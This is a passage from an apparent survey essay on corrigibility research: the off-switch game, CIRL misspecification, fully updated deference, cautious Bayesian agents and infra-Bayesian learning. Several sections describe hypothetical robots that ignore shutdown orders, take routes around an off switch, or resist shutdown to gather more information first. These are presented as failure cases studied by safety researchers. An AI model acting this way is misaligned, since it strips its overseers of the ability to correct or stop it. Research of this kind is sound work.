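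Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action best, so a robot that maximises a weighted sum will never follow an order to take it. If a person orders it anyway, she may care about something the robot doesn't represent. When some weights do make the ordered action best, a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from that order alone will obey, provided the weights can be large enough.

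The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is clearly below 1, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test relies on maximum likelihood because a robot that uses the posterior mean may disobey a sensible first order. Under maximum likelihood, the robot's actions also stay the same if it is wrong about how noisy the person's choices are.

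The test can miss small omissions. With one feature, only the two extreme actions out of ten can be best under some choice of weights, but with nine features, barring coincidences, all ten can be. A robot that has nine of the ten relevant features would therefore pass the test every time in this set-up.

### A sign error in the reward

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe path is worth 1. A risky path is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54, and the robot doesn't know that such errors are possible.

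The faulty robot takes the risky path whatever she orders, because it expects at least 2 either way. She loses 50 in 5% of all cases as a result, so the average outcome is about −1.05 even if she gives the best possible orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Code that forces the robot to shut down on command raises the achievable average to 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can switch it off, it takes that route.

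Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown is also fragile. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down and produces nothing. If the reward equals the value the robot expects from continuing, its behavior depends on whether avoiding the switch brings a tiny gain or a tiny loss.

The theorems assume a correct posterior, and these examples show that their conclusion can fail without one. Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey first and check how well it predicts the human's orders, but Carey constructs a robot for which this approach fails. The robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it predicts the orders perfectly. After the trial period it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, it permanently ignores the order to shut down. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a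 robot with no incentive to remove it.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accept much of this criticism. (A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or switch it off.) In a comment on the post, Gleave calls misspecification a real problem but replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. He adds that, to the best of his knowledge, the inventors of these games never believed the games solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. He would rather have an assistant that asks permission when it is really unsure than one that asks before every minor action, "so long as the robot has calibrated uncertainty".

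Carey seems right to demand that an off switch work independently of the reward model. The switch is mainly for cases where something else has already gone wrong, and a posterior that excludes the truth can be badly calibrated. It is still reasonable not to want an assistant that asks about everything.

### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide. In Freedman and Gleave's simple 100-round example, a robot proposes an action and the person tells it to shut down. The robot still has 99 rounds to find a better action, so it does nothing for one round and then proposes something else. Letting the person also answer "not this, but stay on" removes the problem, as long as she answers rationally.

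Researchers at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this worry into the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose a robot considers three reward functions equally likely. For each one, it can achieve an outcome worth 10 under that function and nothing under the other two. If people switch it off, they will achieve an outcome worth 4 under whichever function is true. Guessing which function is true is worth 3.3 on average, so the robot would rather be switched off. But it can also resist, study people until it knows which function is true, and then act. That is worth nearly 10, so a robot that foresees this option has a reason to resist now.

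If one of the three rewards is true, resisting is also better for people, at least as that reward measures it. If all three are wrong, the robot's calculation is the same, but the result could be terrible for people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. It identifies the second case as the crux of their disagreement, which is about whether the robot could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and that nobody can correct.

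Russell replies that this could happen only if designers gave zero prior probability to everything except a few bad rewards. If the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that would give people 99.9% of the possible benefit when maximised, people would still probably do far better than by their own efforts. Russell adds that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the robot has a reason to let people veto it unless observing is certain to be harmless.

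Yudkowsky answers that the robot stops deferring once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any rule people can now write down for learning values would settle far from what they value, even after all that evidence.

Russell's 0.1% argument is sound given how he defines closeness, but a designer would still have to know that a reward is close in this strong sense, which is the hard part. A low average error doesn't show that, as the earlier example of the overrated harmful response illustrates. The exchange doesn't prove that such a prior is impossible. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule people can write down is a prediction that the statistical theorems neither prove nor refute.

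The games also assume that the person knows her own reward. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes someone who tells a robot that she wants money and confirms this when it asks if she is sure. A robot that assumes she knows her true reward then maximises money. A robot that assumes she has only partial views would ask about cases where money comes without the things she associates with it.

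### Broad priors, catch-alls and caps on certainty

The simplest response to a missing hypothesis is to include more hypotheses. Milli and colleagues' simulations support adding features, and a robot with every relevant feature regains its guarantee. But the guarantee also requires a correct model of how people choose, which the shopper's robot lacked. Carey adds that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real systems will use approximations that introduce their own errors.

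A catch-all hypothesis can restore some incentive to defer. Suppose the robot gives 99% probability to its earlier belief, under which the action's value has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and 1% to "none of the above", under which the value has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Letting a rational person decide is then worth 0.04, almost four million times as much as before.

Bayes' rule can soon remove this protection. If the listed hypotheses predict her choices better than the catch-all by 0.1 nats per choice, the catch-all's probability falls from 1% to less than one in two million after 100 choices. The designer could hold it at 1% regardless of the data, but that would no longer be Bayesian updating. For the Boltzmann-rational person, 1% would also be too low, because the robot would prefer to ask only if the catch-all had a probability of at least about 6%.

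Capping certainty, as a coarsened posterior does, has a similar effect. In the normal example, a cap of 15 signals keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 or more, and the value of asking a rational person stays at about 0.004. Asking a Boltzmann-rational person is worthwhile only if the standard deviation stays above 1.4, which requires a cap of about one signal, so the robot would learn almost nothing. The cap also does not move the centre of the posterior. If the belief settles around 5 instead of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 again gives the robot practically no reason to ask.

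These figures come from applying statistical methods to the off-switch game. They don't prove that either method keeps an agent deferential when the true reward is missing.

### Cautious Bayesian agents

Other proposals change how the agent acts on its posterior. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps its most probable world models until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

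Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, from a very broad class. For each such event, the agent's hypotheses include a pessimistic twin of the true environment. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. As long as the agent takes the twin seriously, causing the event looks worthless. If w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is the twin's prior probability relative to it, then

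$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes the event for the first time})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-b}{c\,w}$$

With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires b = 0.9999999. If the true environment is missing, w is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The twins may still protect against the event, however. Suppose each hypothesis on a finite list has a twin for that event, with one hundredth of the original's prior weight. A twin and its original make the same predictions until the event happens, so no data before then can change the ratio between their weights, and the twins together hold 1/101 of the posterior. If b is above 100/101, the agent always considers at least one twin, so it never causes the event on its own initiative, even if every hypothesis is wrong. This follows from the same construction, but it requires twins for the particular event that matters. Either someone has to think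 of that event or the hypothesis set has to be broad enough to cover it, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is intractable for a set that broad.

They also prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Both proofs assume the true environment is in the set. If it isn't, the agent might stop asking while still doing worse than the mentor.

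Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar caution to block individual actions. Their guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any remaining theory assigns that action too high a probability of harm. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, and so never underestimates the probability of harm.

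This guarantee also holds only if the true theory is in the set. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, their convergence result carries over to the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the harm bound then applies to the harm those theories predict, and they can be badly wrong about untried actions, as the translation agency's model was about rushed days.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions, in which a reward above some threshold caused an explosion. The guardrails blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, and explosions were frequent when it was close to 1. At values in between, the guardrails did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The agent considered at most 1,024 hypotheses, and the true reward was always among them, so the test doesn't show what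 happens when it is missing. The researchers list as an open problem how to use theories that describe only part of the world, and suggest that such theories could remove the need for one hypothesis that gets everything right.

Later designs, such as the one in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, still rely on this assumption. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible, in a demanding sense, across a certain class of environments, and instead proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the task. Deference then no longer depends on uncertainty about the task reward, so a concentrated posterior can't remove it. The agent still has to predict which actions violate the safety objectives, and a wrong world model could make those predictions wrong.

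### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism* is an attempt at a theory of learning that doesn't assume that any hypothesis is exactly true. Each hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its worst expected result over the set. Statisticians call a closed, convex set of this kind a *credal set*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesian hypotheses include an offset as well as the probabilities.

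For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, one such hypothesis could be that the chance of heads is between 55% and 65%, and may vary within that range. This is true of the coin, although it doesn't specify the exact chance. Under this hypothesis, an even-money bet on heads gains at least 0.10 per unit staked on average, so the agent bets on heads, whereas the coin analyst bet on tails.

The theory still needs one of the sets to contain the truth. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) states a similar requirement, "credal realisability", in a related setting. This requirement is much weaker than requiring an exact hypothesis, but wide sets give weak guarantees. If the range were 40% to 70%, a bet on either side could lose money on average, and the agent would refuse to bet.

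The clearest results so far concern bandit problems. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that an agent with hypotheses of this kind has total regret of order √N after N choices, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average regret shrinks towards zero. This regret is measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier target than the best possible result, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains. For the coin, the target is a gain of 0.10 per bet, not the 0.20 that heads really earns. The 2024 paper left open when agents could compute such choices efficiently and how to extend the theory to reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper on infra-Bayesian agents studies reinforcement learning in a finite setting and reports better worst-case robustness than classical methods.

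The same rule would change the off-switch game. Suppose the robot's set contains every normal belief with standard deviation 0.2 and a mean between −1 and 3. In the worst case, acting at once loses 1 and asking a rational person loses nothing, so the robot asks even though each belief in the set is narrow. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, asking loses 0.26 in the worst case, and the robot switches itself off instead. This calculation is also an extrapolation, because the bandit theorems are about agents that observe their own payoffs, and this robot has to infer them from what the person does.
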